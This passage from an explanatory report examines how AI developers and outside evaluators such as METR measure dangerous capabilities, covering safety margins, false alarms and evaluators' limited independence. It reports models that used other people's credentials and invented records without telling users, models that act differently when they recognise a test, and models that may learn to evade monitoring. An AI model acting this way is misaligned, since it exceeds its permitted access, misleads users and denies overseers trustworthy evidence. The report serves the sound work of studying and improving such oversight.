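This decline makes good test results harder to interpret. If a new model mentions less often that it is being tested, it may have recognised fewer tests or written down less of its reasoning. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

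### Acting on uncertain measurements

A safety margin allows a developer to use an imprecise test. METR could place the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, only between 75 and 350 minutes, but still judged the model a low-risk improvement. A range that wide is acceptable when all of it is well below the dangerous level. But a margin can also make a developer stop long before it needs to. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours and the developer stops at 10. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the developer gives up eight months of models that were not yet dangerous.

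Another response is to treat an ability as present until tests rule it out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI partly did with Astra in August. As models improve, ruling out an ability becomes so hard that almost every new model will come under the stricter rules. That is tolerable if the rules require a classifier that occasionally blocks a biologist's legitimate work, but if they require a halt, this approach could end development without anyone having shown that a model is dangerous.

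Developers can also test throughout training, so they can stop before a model is finished, but more tests mean more false alarms. If a harmless model goes through ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The tests also have to keep changing. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even when it uses real conversations. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI reports that basing tests on real incidents and using them to improve its models led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI has also given AI agents large amounts of computation to search for failures, and they found models that had used other people's credentials and invented records without telling the user.

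Outside testers have less reason to find what the company hopes for, but they often have only the few days or weeks between a model's completion and its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs also constrain them. They may also lack independence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

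As a compromise for biology, the trial's co-author suggests running quick tests on every model and a laboratory trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide. Companies would build safeguards in advance so they could tighten them as soon as a trial showed the need. The co-author accepts that this works only if a company can correct a release afterwards. It would not work for open-weight models, or for a danger that could do irreversible damage between trials.

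### Is measurement good enough?

METR's assessment of Sol illustrates the case for acting on present tests. Its main measurement failed, but METR could still reach a conclusion about one threshold from other scores, a long record of earlier models and information about incidents inside OpenAI. AISI likewise considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, although it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

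*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the evidence too weak to use. Anthropic still uses its tests, but is making them more realistic and also wants arguments for safety that don't depend on them.

How good a measurement has to be depends on the decision it supports. The evidence in 2026 is good enough to justify stronger safeguards, which a developer can relax later if the worry turns out to be wrong. It is much weaker grounds for halting development at a precise number, because a company under the pressure that Karnofsky described could choose the most favourable way of counting. Perplexity at least doesn't depend on whether a model cheats at a task. The evidence is weakest for the claim that a very capable model is well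 aligned. METR says that pre-release tests alone can't show whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, and that checking this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.
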